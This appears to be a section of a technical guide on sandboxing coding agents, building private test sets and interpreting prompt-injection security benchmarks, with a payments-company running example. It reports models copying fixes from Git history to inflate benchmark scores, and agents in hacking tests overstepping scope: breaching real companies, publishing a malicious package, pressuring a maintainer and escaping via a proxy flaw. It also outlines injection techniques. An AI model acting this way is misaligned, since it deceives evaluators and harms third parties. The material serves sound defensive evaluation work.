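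None of these methods prevents misuse. An agent in Docker's sandbox can still open issues and pull requests as the user could, even when only the proxy holds the GitHub token. The agent in GitLost never had the token either, but it could request a private file through the gateway. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their vault. The score for credentials with too many permissions improved least, from 20 to 15 on a 25-point scale, because an agent can still use a hidden token to delete data if the token allows it.

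### Granting authority for one session

Most of these restrictions apply equally to everything an agent does in a session. CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues built, instead gives each agent its own permissions, within a maximum fixed before any agent reads the repository. It starts afresh every session, so permissions can't carry over to the next one, as those saved with "don't ask again" can.

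Each permission, or capability, is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test that a call's arguments must pass, such as "the path is inside the source folder". The harness runs a tool call only if the calling agent holds a capability for that type of effect and the arguments pass that capability's test. An agent can delegate (e, φ′) to another agent only if every argument that passes φ′ also passes φ. For example, an agent that can write to the source folder can give another agent permission to write to just one file in it, and no later delegation can widen that permission.

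At the payments company, one agent would run the refund test and another would edit the rounding code. If a tampered currency library printed a false instruction in the test output to change another payment file, the agent running the test would read it but couldn't write to any source file. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow source edits during the test too, because the repair requires them.

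Bouras and colleagues also tried a policy tailored to each task in advance but applied to all the agents alike. Agents still took the harmful action in 33 of 75 runs under this policy, compared with 3 of 75 under CapScope. All three involved text in AGENTS.md. Some permissions were wider than the job needed, and planted text could influence which permissions one agent requested for another, though never beyond the maximum.

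CapScope raised the mean time per run from 145 seconds with no restrictions to 316 seconds, partly because agents kept repeating blocked actions. In two of its seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out a necessary write permission. A user could have granted it, but the test allowed no approvals.

The experiment used five small Python repairs and one model, qwen3.5-flash. Larger jobs would probably need more corrections to the predicted permissions. CapScope also doesn't keep data secret. An agent allowed to search files can read outside its assigned folders, and a permitted read followed by a permitted write can move data.

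### Restricting the refund agent

The payments company can run the whole harness in a container, because Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover file tools, MCP servers or hooks. A fixed program outside the container can open the pull request after the agent stops, so the agent needs no GitHub token and GitHub can stay off the list of allowed domains.

| Resource | Setting | What the agent can still do |
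|---|---|---|
| Code | A copy of the latest version, with invented transactions in the test data | Read and change all the refund code |
| Packages | The company's own copy of the registry | Install a library that someone has tampered with |
| Test database | A disposable one inside the container | Damage data that nobody needs |
| Processor's key | A new test key, added by a proxy for the processor's test system only | Make unwanted test payments |
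| Issue tracker | Read access to the assigned issue | Follow an instruction in the merchant's complaint |
| Other destinations | The model's address only | Send code to the model's vendor |
| Live payment system | No credentials, and deployment in a separate job | Affect it through code that a reviewer merges |

The agent loses some useful context. It can't look up when the rounding changed without the history, and without web access it can't read the currency library's release notes unless the developer adds them to the request. The company should replay a few old fixes in the container to find out what else is missing.

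The payment processor's test system is the most likely remaining route for leaking source code. Outsiders may be able to open test accounts there, just as they can rent storage buckets from Amazon, so the proxy should reject any request that doesn't carry the company's own placeholder. A hijacked agent could still put source code in a test payment, but the payment would go to the company's own account.

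No network or credential limit prevents the agent from writing a harmful change. If the agent responds to the merchant's complaint by rounding certain refunds in the merchant's favour, and the tests don't cover those amounts, the change can reach customers once a reviewer merges it.

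## Private test sets and custom tasks: how they are built, what they show and what they expose

A company that replays a few old fixes to check its restrictions has the beginnings of a private test set. If it builds a full one, the solutions can leak to the agent, which makes the score meaningless, and private material can leak out of the company.

### From old changes to test tasks

The company first has to choose which changes to use. For SWE-Bench Pro, Scale Labs looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature and made new tests pass. It left out changes of ten lines or fewer, so the two-line refund fix wouldn't qualify. That suits a benchmark meant to be hard, but a company whose agents mostly make small repairs would learn more from testing them on changes of that size.

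Labels such as "bug fix" and "new feature" are a poor guide to what a task involves. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks on three measures: how widely the accepted solution spreads across the repository, how much of it is new code, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two measures, even when the label was the same. In one "feature" benchmark, the tasks only involve modifying existing functions, while another deletes at least 100 lines of working code and requires the agent to restore them.

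A team can calculate the same measures for its own finished work. The second is the number of lines added divided by the total number of lines added and removed. The refund fix replaces two lines with two others and scores 0.5, while a change that only adds code scores 1. Across the six agent setups tested, the tasks solved tended to involve changes that were less spread out and code that was less central. A test set of isolated fixes could therefore overstate how well an agent will do if it mostly works on shared code.

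Next, the company restores the code as it was before the change. Moving the working folder back to an earlier commit isn't enough, because Git still stores the later commits, including the fix. SWE-Bench Pro's containers had this problem. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports a Datacurve analysis in which Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used the stored fix in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, though most models didn't. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the Git history.

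The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, closed this route in its own runs by giving the agent a new repository with a single commit, and stopped it from downloading the repaired code by blocking GitHub's addresses in the container (CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). The old history stays elsewhere in the container until grading, and CAIS warns that more powerful models may find other ways to cheat. The research group Epoch AI removes only the history after the original issue, but allows no network access (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*).

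For private code, the single commit also hides old passwords in the history. But blocking GitHub may not be enough to hide the fix, because a test agent that is still connected to the company's issue tracker can open the closed ticket and read how a colleague fixed the refund.

The company then writes the request. Scale Labs' staff assembled each one from the issue, the commit messages and the pull request. They added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where needed, the function names the tests use. A request can easily contain too little or too much. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that some hidden tests checked for details missing from the request, while others were so loose that an incomplete fix passed. It attributes these faults to the tests having been written to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution.

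At the other extreme, the request contains the solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a review of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench. In 32.67% of them, the issue or its comments contained the solution, and another 31.08% passed only because the tests were weak. Without those cases, the agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. Rewriting the request can remove the solution and also lets the payments company remove the merchant's name, but it removes the outsider's text that a production agent would have to handle.

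Building a container for each task creates more copies of the repository. Scale Labs had engineers prepare these containers, ran the tests on each accepted solution several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. CAIS's 731 container images take up 2.3 terabytes, or about 3 GB each. If the payments company made 50 tasks from the refund repository this way, it would have 50 more copies of its code. Each would also include the old transactions unless someone replaced them. A registry password used during the build could also remain in every image.

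Finally, the company keeps the tests and the accepted fix away from the agent until the agent has stopped. The company should also try to fool the grader. On an enterprise benchmark, Jarmak graded a dummy agent that only repeated each instruction. Some graders gave the agent credit, and one gave it full marks because that grader searched for words already in the instruction.

Running the tests can expose them too, since a hosted model's vendor receives, and may keep, whatever the agent reads. Jarmak notes that a private set loses its protection once its owner releases it, shares it widely with vendors or uses it repeatedly while developing an agent. Repeated use is a problem even if nothing leaves the company. If the payments team edits its AGENTS.md after each failed task and keeps whatever raises the score, the file will come to fit those tasks, and the score will overstate how well the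 agent does on new ones. Jarmak recommends setting some tasks aside before any tuning starts and recording each time someone uses them.

### Public and private scores on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories and 276 commercial tasks from 18 repositories that Scale Labs bought from startups. Another 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source repositories, stay private so that Scale Labs can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

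In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9% (Scale Labs). If each task counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's drop is about 3 to 13 percentage points. The interval for Claude Opus 4.1 runs from slightly below zero to about 10, so its drop could be due to chance.

The gap appears much larger in a later version of the Scale Labs paper, where GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial set. However, the higher public score probably comes from runs with looser limits. Early runs on Scale Labs' leaderboard had a cost cap and a limit of 50 steps, while later ones had no cost cap and a limit of 250 steps.

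The harness alone can make a difference this large. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4-mini, it solved 38.3% of the public tasks in a bare command-line harness and 50.7% in Codex. That 12.4-point difference is larger than both of the drops from 2025, so a company comparing its own tasks with public ones needs to use the same harness and limits for both.

Public scores have risen well above their 2025 levels. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale Labs' public leaderboard with 61.5%, and OpenAI has reported 80.3%. The commercial scores above come from much weaker models, so they don't indicate how large the gap between public and commercial scores is for current models.

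They also don't reveal why private code was harder. Jarmak defines the effect of public exposure on model m as

gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control),

where the control tasks are unpublished but equally difficult. Scale Labs' commercial tasks come from different companies and different kinds of software, and nobody matched them to the public tasks for difficulty. GPT-5 may have done worse because it hadn't seen the code before, because the tasks were harder, or both.

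### What makes company tasks hard

PACE-Bench, from October 2026, tests agents on company work they are unlikely to have memorised. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) started with 43 production tasks, each recorded with a conversation between a developer and an agent, the starting code and the change the developer accepted. They combined each task's original documents and the developer's later clarifications into a single request, then turned the requests and accepted changes into 750 criteria, which experts checked.

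Passing tests doesn't guarantee that a change meets every business requirement, so a model judges each criterion as covered, partly covered or missing. These earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and the score for a task is

S = 100 × Σ wᵢφᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where φᵢ is the credit for criterion i and wᵢ its weight. The weights reflect business importance and how directly a reviewer can check the criterion. A delivery is complete if it scores at least 95 and no criterion is missing. The model's verdicts agreed with the experts' consensus 95.2% of the time.

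Suppose the payments company asks for a monthly refund report. An agent might write the report correctly but never add it to the menu, so no user can open it. The agent would get credit for the report but fail to deliver the feature. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average score, 78.1, but completed only six of the 43 tasks (14.0%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 7% to 27%). Across the eight main models, 72.0% of the lost credit came from code that was unfinished or not connected to the rest of the system.

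The size of a task had little to do with its score, and how much the agent had to infer mattered more. The eight models averaged 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria were implicit in the request, and 56.8 where more than half were. A company that adds detailed requirements to its test tasks, as Scale Labs did, may therefore get a higher score than its agents will achieve on ordinary requests.

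The accepted changes averaged 98.35 on the same scale, so the standard was achievable. But those changes were made in conversations where the developer could correct the agent, while the tested agents received one request and had to finish alone. The 14.0% result therefore reflects unattended work better than work with a developer present.

### Separating memory from difficulty

To measure the effect of memory, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change only how familiar the code looks. Chen, Yang and colleagues did this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026) with a system called SchrodingerRepo.

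Researchers first checked what models remembered about SWE-bench Verified by giving them each task's identifier and parts of the issue, but no code. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks produced clear evidence of leaked data, such as the names of the correct files. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the fix or the tests.

SchrodingerRepo then disguised the repositories. It reworded the request, reordered the code within files, rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour, and replaced the project's own names. For instance, "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite" everywhere the agent looks. The researchers ran the tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code behaved as before and still contained the bug.

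| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Average actions, original → disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 → 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 → 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 → 92.4 |

Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, for Gemini, probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark, because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, replacing names lowered success the most of any single change (6.0 to 7.4 points), while rewording the request lowered it by at most 2.0 points.

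An odd name like "LedgerSuite" could confuse any reader, even one who had never seen the original. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the view that the disguise mainly removes familiarity, but the test was small and covered only one model. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise cut GPT-5.4-mini's score by about a quarter. The same drop here would have meant 14 or 15 solved tasks instead of 19, and random variation could mask a difference that small.

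GPT-5.4-mini kept about three-quarters of its score, so even if memory explains the whole drop, most of its success doesn't depend on recognising the code. The low score on the newer tasks doesn't measure memory, since those tasks may be harder.

A company's private code contains no famous names for an agent to recognise, so its bugs make useful tests however old they are, provided that no vendor has trained on them.

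### More exploration, more exposure

Chen and colleagues also sorted the extra actions by type for two models. Between 81.6% and 83.6% were exploration (moving around the repository, searching, reading files and running small experiments). In one task from the web framework Django, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same fix both times.

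None of these studies measured security, but unfamiliar code probably increases an agent's exposure. An agent that explores more reads more files, including settings files with keys and text written by outsiders. If one file in 100 contained something risky and the agent opened files at random, its chance of opening at least one risky file would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ after n files, which is 9.6% for ten files and 18.2% for 20. Agents don't choose at random, however, and a search for how refunds reach the card processor would lead quite directly to the file with the key.

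The size of the effect on private code is uncertain. On the 110 newer tasks, the disguise added only about 8% to the number of actions, presumably because the model didn't already know that code. Without the disguise, it averaged 15.8 actions on these tasks, compared with 11.3 on the well-known repositories, although the tasks differ in other ways too. The payments company can measure its own exposure by recording which files the agent opens in each test run and comparing them with the files a developer needed for the original fix.

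### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several organisations found that agents had acted on real systems during tests of hacking skill. In these tests, an agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, but the incidents are still relevant to a company testing a coding agent because they depended on what the testers assumed about the environment.

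The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models in July. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

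In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. The sandbox allowed the connection, so no agent broke out of it.

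AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it didn't cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the full explanation. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity only after unusual data transfers. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

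In other tests, a configuration error at Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, left the internet on when testers believed it was off. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access.

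- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 entered that company's systems, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in all four runs that the systems were real, and continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
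- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application after failing to reach its intended target. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact hadn't noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is a very small share, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 took place in the misconfigured environment, so the figure doesn't show how often this happened among agents that had internet access by mistake.

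Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude had been told that nothing it could reach was real. This explains the early part of each run better than the later part of the Opus 4.7 runs, when the model had worked out that this was false. Anthropic also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

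OpenAI reported a similar case at Irregular, where one of its models exploited a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. Meta confirmed on 5 August that an error by Irregular had let a Meta model hack another company, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says that Meta didn't disclose which organisation it had breached. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in a test by Irregular in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison. In two cases, it used credentials from a public repository. Google said that Gemini stopped each time after determining that the systems belonged to a real company.

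Before each run, Irregular could have tried to contact an outside address from every machine the agent could use, and cancelled the run if any attempt succeeded. This simple check would probably have caught its error. The payments company should do the same before testing an agent on old refund bugs, since a test that reaches the live processor could move real money. It can also give fictional merchants web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so no real business can have the same address.

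That check would have passed in OpenAI's own test environment, which blocked direct internet access. But the models could use a package registry proxy, a server that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies for internal use. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in this proxy and used it to get online. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, which it has since deactivated.

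The payments company's test container depends on the same kind of service if its copy of the package registry fetches missing packages on demand. For test runs, the company can instead load the packages in advance onto a registry with no internet connection. An agent that compromised this registry would still be offline, but it could tamper with packages that later runs install unless the company restores the registry between runs.

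## Benchmark assumptions that fail in private deployments

Security benchmarks for coding agents make assumptions about the environment, as the hacking tests at Irregular do, and also about the attacker and the person giving the instructions. A company that relies on a published score also relies on those assumptions.

### How three security benchmarks work

A security benchmark gives the agent a legitimate job, plants an attack in something the agent will read, and checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Benchmarks differ in who the attacker is, what they can steal and what counts as success.

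*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write an issue or supply accompanying material, such as a comment or a PDF. The attacker wants the agent to make an unsafe change, such as installing a dependency or altering the repository's configuration, rather than steal anything. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the action, which happened in 66.5% of runs on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. Almost all the refusals came from the models, not the harnesses. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports that the 4,176 runs used 696 variants of only six issues, from two Python repositories, and the same developer request every time.

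*RepoGuardBench* tests small models that a company can run on its own hardware. The attacker controls one kind of repository text, such as a README, a code comment or a test log, and the attack goals are harmless. The benchmark separates unsafe actions that the model proposes from those that take effect. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest proposed an unsafe action 83% of the time. The smallest never did, but it may have been too weak to follow the attacker's instructions. In a strict sandbox, 2.1% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because a rule file got the agent to delete tests. The sandbox checked where the agent made changes, and the tests were in a place it was allowed to change.

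Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI* plants canaries, which are fake secrets used to detect leaks, in environment variables and a file. Each of its 45 samples asks the agent to fix a bug, and 35 contain an attack. The container has no network connection, so a secret can't leave, but the scorer counts a theft if a canary appears in the agent's messages or tool output. For other attacks, it checks for a marked command or changes to files such as Git hooks.

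In CodeIPI results from 9 April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted 88.6% of attacks and GPT-4.1 resisted 97.1%. Five days later, Inspect Evals corrected the scorer to check tool results for canaries, so the published figures may count some leaks as resistance. Weak models can also look safe because an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to do harm. GPT-4o mini resisted 85.7% of the attacks but completed only 44.4% of the tasks.

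| | IssueTrojanBench | RepoGuardBench | CodeIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | An issue, or something that comes with it | One kind of repository text | An issue, code comment, README or configuration file |
| The agent's job | Six issues, with one standard request | 94 repair tasks | 45 bug fixes, ten of them without an attack |
| What is at stake | Unsafe changes | Nothing, because the goals are inert | Fake secrets |
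| What counts as success | The agent carries out the action | The agent proposes the action, or the action takes effect | A canary appears, a marked command runs or a protected file changes |
| Attack success | 66.5% | 0% to 83% proposed, depending on model size | 2.9% to 31.4%, depending on the model |

Prompt injection looks nearly solved in CodeIPI's results, but IssueTrojanBench's results might lead a company to ban coding agents. The percentages can't be compared directly because the benchmarks used different models, attacks and definitions of success. Benchmarks also don't always measure usefulness; of ten earlier coding-agent studies that Zhu and colleagues compared with HarnessSecurity-Bench, only five checked whether the agent did its job.

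### An attack outside the test set

None of the 720 attempts succeeded in Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode, which was well designed in several ways. According to Anthropic, which commissioned the test, Trajectory Labs kept the 72 scenarios secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would do irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

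However, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. A real attacker can tune an attack against the model a company uses. Claude Code and Codex also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in the vendors' own browser tools.

The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode and 19.03% of the time with full access. The average against the Claude models with permission prompts bypassed was 0.09%. These percentages match 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts, and two in 2,160, so each model probably faced all 720 attempts. The low rate for the Claude models suggests that auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is good evidence that these models resist these particular attacks, but it provides little evidence of how the classifier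 would handle an attack that got past the model.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that ran his code on a user's machine through Claude Code. Claude Code was running in auto mode with Opus 5, one of the three models Trajectory Labs had tested. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he ran three variants five times each, and each succeeded three or four times (60% to 80%). He called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". He had designed the attack to get past this product, so the rate doesn't apply to attacks in general.

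In the attack discussed in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), the attacker prepares an environment in which the agent's own reasonable steps cause the harm, without the model ever following a planted instruction. Willison first discussed the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it doesn't fit the usual definition. A benchmark made up only of planted instructions would leave it out. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

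According to Rehberger, Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed and described it as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic considers operating-system isolation and control of network traffic to be the real boundary. A company that read only the result of 0 in 720 could easily have concluded that auto mode was itself a security boundary.

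A defence can stop one kind of attack and miss another. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested defences that separate instructions from data. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the strongest defences. Attacks using false data that the model mistakes for trustworthy information, such as the name of a comment's author, succeeded up to 50% of the time. In these attacks, the agent still does what the user asked but acts on false information, so a defence that looks for instructions doesn't detect them. The paper also demonstrated these attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and all three vendors acknowledged the reports.

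### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4% if the attempts are independent, but ten runs of the same scenario may not be. In GitInject, the five runs of each attack on GitHub always gave the same result. If the same is true of the ten runs of each scenario in Trajectory Labs' test, it has only 72 independent results and the bound rises to about 4%. IssueTrojanBench's 4,176 runs may not be independent either, since they come from six issues.

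The bounds cover only attacks like the 72 in the test, so they don't apply to Rehberger's attack or conflict with its result. That attack succeeded in three of five runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 23% to 88%, and even the low end is well above 4%.

Even a small success rate matters if an attacker can try many times. The chance that at least one of n independent attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

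| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33.0% | 98.2% |
| 4% | 33.5% | 98.3% | Over 99.9% |

The number of attacks the agent reads is n, not the number of jobs it does. It is zero if nobody plants an attack in the payments company's complaints, but it could reach 100 in an afternoon if a fraudster uses a script to submit attacks through the complaint form. The 0.4% and 4% rows are upper bounds, so the true rate for attacks of this kind could be much lower.

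The formula is less useful if the same text always gets the same result. Repeating a failed attack 100 times then achieves nothing, so n is the number of different attacks. Real attackers can vary their attacks, as Levi did when he reworded the GitLost request until it worked. A benchmark that counts each failed version as a success for the defence does not measure whether an attacker eventually gets in.

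### The same attack with a different request

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the developer's request and keeps the attack fixed, whereas most benchmarks do the reverse. (This is a different team from the one behind HarnessSecurity-Bench.) Its benchmark, CIPR, hides malicious code in 20 real repositories. The attacker can change any file, for example by taking over a contributor's account, and so has more power than someone who can only write an issue. The attack succeeds if a fake secret reaches a mock server inside the container.

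The researchers combined four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request, three configurations, the 20 repositories and two ways of planting the code, for a total of 1,920 runs. All the runs used Codex with GPT-5.4 and needed no approvals. The task made the biggest difference:

| What the user asked for | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Set up the environment | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
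| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

Part of the explanation is that running the whole test suite also runs anything hidden in it, while an agent fixing a bug may run only a few tests. The agent also treats files differently depending on its task. It opened the planted file in most runs of both the test task and the setup task, but warned the user in only 8.2% of test runs, compared with 30.9% of setup runs. In one pair of runs on the JavaScript library axios, the agent setting up the project inspected a configuration file and flagged a suspicious command, while the agent running the tests treated the planted file as part of the test tooling and ran it.

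CodeIPI and RepoGuardBench consist of repair tasks, the kind with the lowest attack success in CIPR. If 60% of the payments agent's jobs were bug fixes, 30% were test runs and 10% were environment setups, CIPR's rates would give an average attack success in a poisoned repository of 0.6 × 8.6% + 0.3 × 45.5% + 0.1 × 24.9% = 21.3%. A test made up only of bug fixes would give 8.6%.

The phrasing of the request mattered less. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues based their styles on real requests posted on social media. Attack success was 19.4% with very short, vague requests, compared with 24.2% for the standard wording. The paper gives two conflicting explanations, that the agent explores more and finds the planted file, or that it does less and never reaches it. The paper's example supports the second, since the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before the planted test. Careless requests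 full of typos raised attack success slightly, but that could be chance.

The test compared three configurations: no extra instructions, ordinary skills, and ordinary skills with security rules. The rules led to more warnings but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. A benchmark that counted warnings would have made the rules look more effective than they were.

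Running the tests was also the riskiest task with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which was the most resistant of the four setups. The ranking of tasks by risk is therefore more likely than the percentages to carry over to other products. The percentages could be lower where a person or a classifier reviews commands, since CIPR had no approval step.

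### What the test environment leaves out

A typical benchmark task contains one repository. Even with the same model and harness as in production, it can't reveal a weakness like the one in GitLost, where one token gave access to several repositories.

Benchmark containers also usually hold nothing valuable. CodeIPI's canaries don't give access to anything, so the test ends when one appears. In a real pipeline, a leaked token gives real access, and Isbarov and colleagues point out that some agents can also start further workflows, so a leak can be the start of a longer attack. The lack of real tokens helps explain why simulated tests missed most of the attacks that worked in GitInject.

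Settings also differ between benchmarks and private deployments. By default, CodeIPI includes a prompt that warns the agent about injections, and a company may not use one. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command as of June 2026. Keeping the default settings isn't necessarily safe either, since about half of the protective mechanisms in the HarnessSecurity-Bench survey are off by default. In 2025, Lee and colleagues got five of eight agents to run arbitrary commands in their default settings, and four of them to leak data, without user approval. They combined weaknesses in different parts of the product, which a test of one part at a time could miss. Vendors have since had more than a year to fix those weaknesses.

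HarnessSecurity-Bench starts every run in a fresh container, which makes the runs comparable but removes anything an earlier run might have left behind, such as the instruction file in Novee's Codex attack. None of the ten earlier studies in Zhu and colleagues' comparison covered attacks through an agent's stored knowledge or memory. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests attacks that go through stored state, such as an AGENTS.md file, before carrying out the attacker's action. It also includes 30 ordinary single-session attacks, of which seven succeeded against Codex and five against Claude Code.

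Most security benchmarks assume that harm comes from an attacker, but PixelLeak involved no attacker. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measures 11 kinds of misbehaviour during coding work, including harmful code edits, file operations and system actions. It also reports that giving agents guidelines and special tools reduced average misbehaviour by up to 52% without hurting task performance.

Finally, a benchmark detects only the kinds of harm its author thought to check for. CIPR counts only data theft, and IssueTrojanBench counts only unsafe actions. CodeIPI searches for canaries as text, so it would miss one in a screenshot. An agent can also say it refuses a request and carry it out anyway, so HarnessSecurity-Bench checks the effects of the agent's actions rather than what it wrote. Its checks are still fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that containers and simulated services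 don't fully reproduce real deployments.

### What benchmarks do well, and what a private test can add

Benchmarks are still the best way to answer some questions, because a tester can repeat the same attack and change one thing at a time. CIPR isolated the effect of the task this way. A company couldn't measure that effect from its own incidents, because both the attack and the task would differ each time.

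Benchmarks also allow comparisons between models. CodeIPI's ten attacks in code comments are a small sample, but Claude Sonnet 4 resisted four of them and Sonnet 4.6 resisted nine, which suggests progress on that kind of attack. CodeIPI's testers also know exactly which strings are secret, while a company in production counts only the leaks somebody notices. A single successful attack in a benchmark proves that the version tested has the weakness, but a run of failed attacks is weaker evidence that it is secure, because it covers only the attacks the tester tried.

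A company can keep these advantages and replace many of the assumptions with its own conditions. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) is set at Transurban, a toll-road operator whose engineers had begun using coding agents. It measures how often a malicious skill file gets an agent to call a harmful command, a risk that ordinary coding benchmarks don't cover.

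The payments company could build a similar test around its own work:

- It can use requests that its developers have actually written, in the same proportions as in normal work, including plain requests to run the tests.
- It can give the agent a token for two dummy repositories, one public and one private, and check whether anything moves from one to the other.
- It can put canaries wherever real credentials would be, and use the settings its developers actually have, including any saved permissions.
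- It can run several jobs in a row without resetting the environment, with an attack in the first job and none in the later ones.
- It can include jobs with no attack at all and have a person review every file change and outgoing connection for anything nobody asked for.

Review only partly solves the problem of unforeseen harm, since the reviewer can also miss things. The company also can't remove the assumption that attacks are fixed. It can hire someone to attack the agent and adapt after each failed attempt, as Rehberger or Levi would, but the test will still be limited to the attacks that person thinks of.

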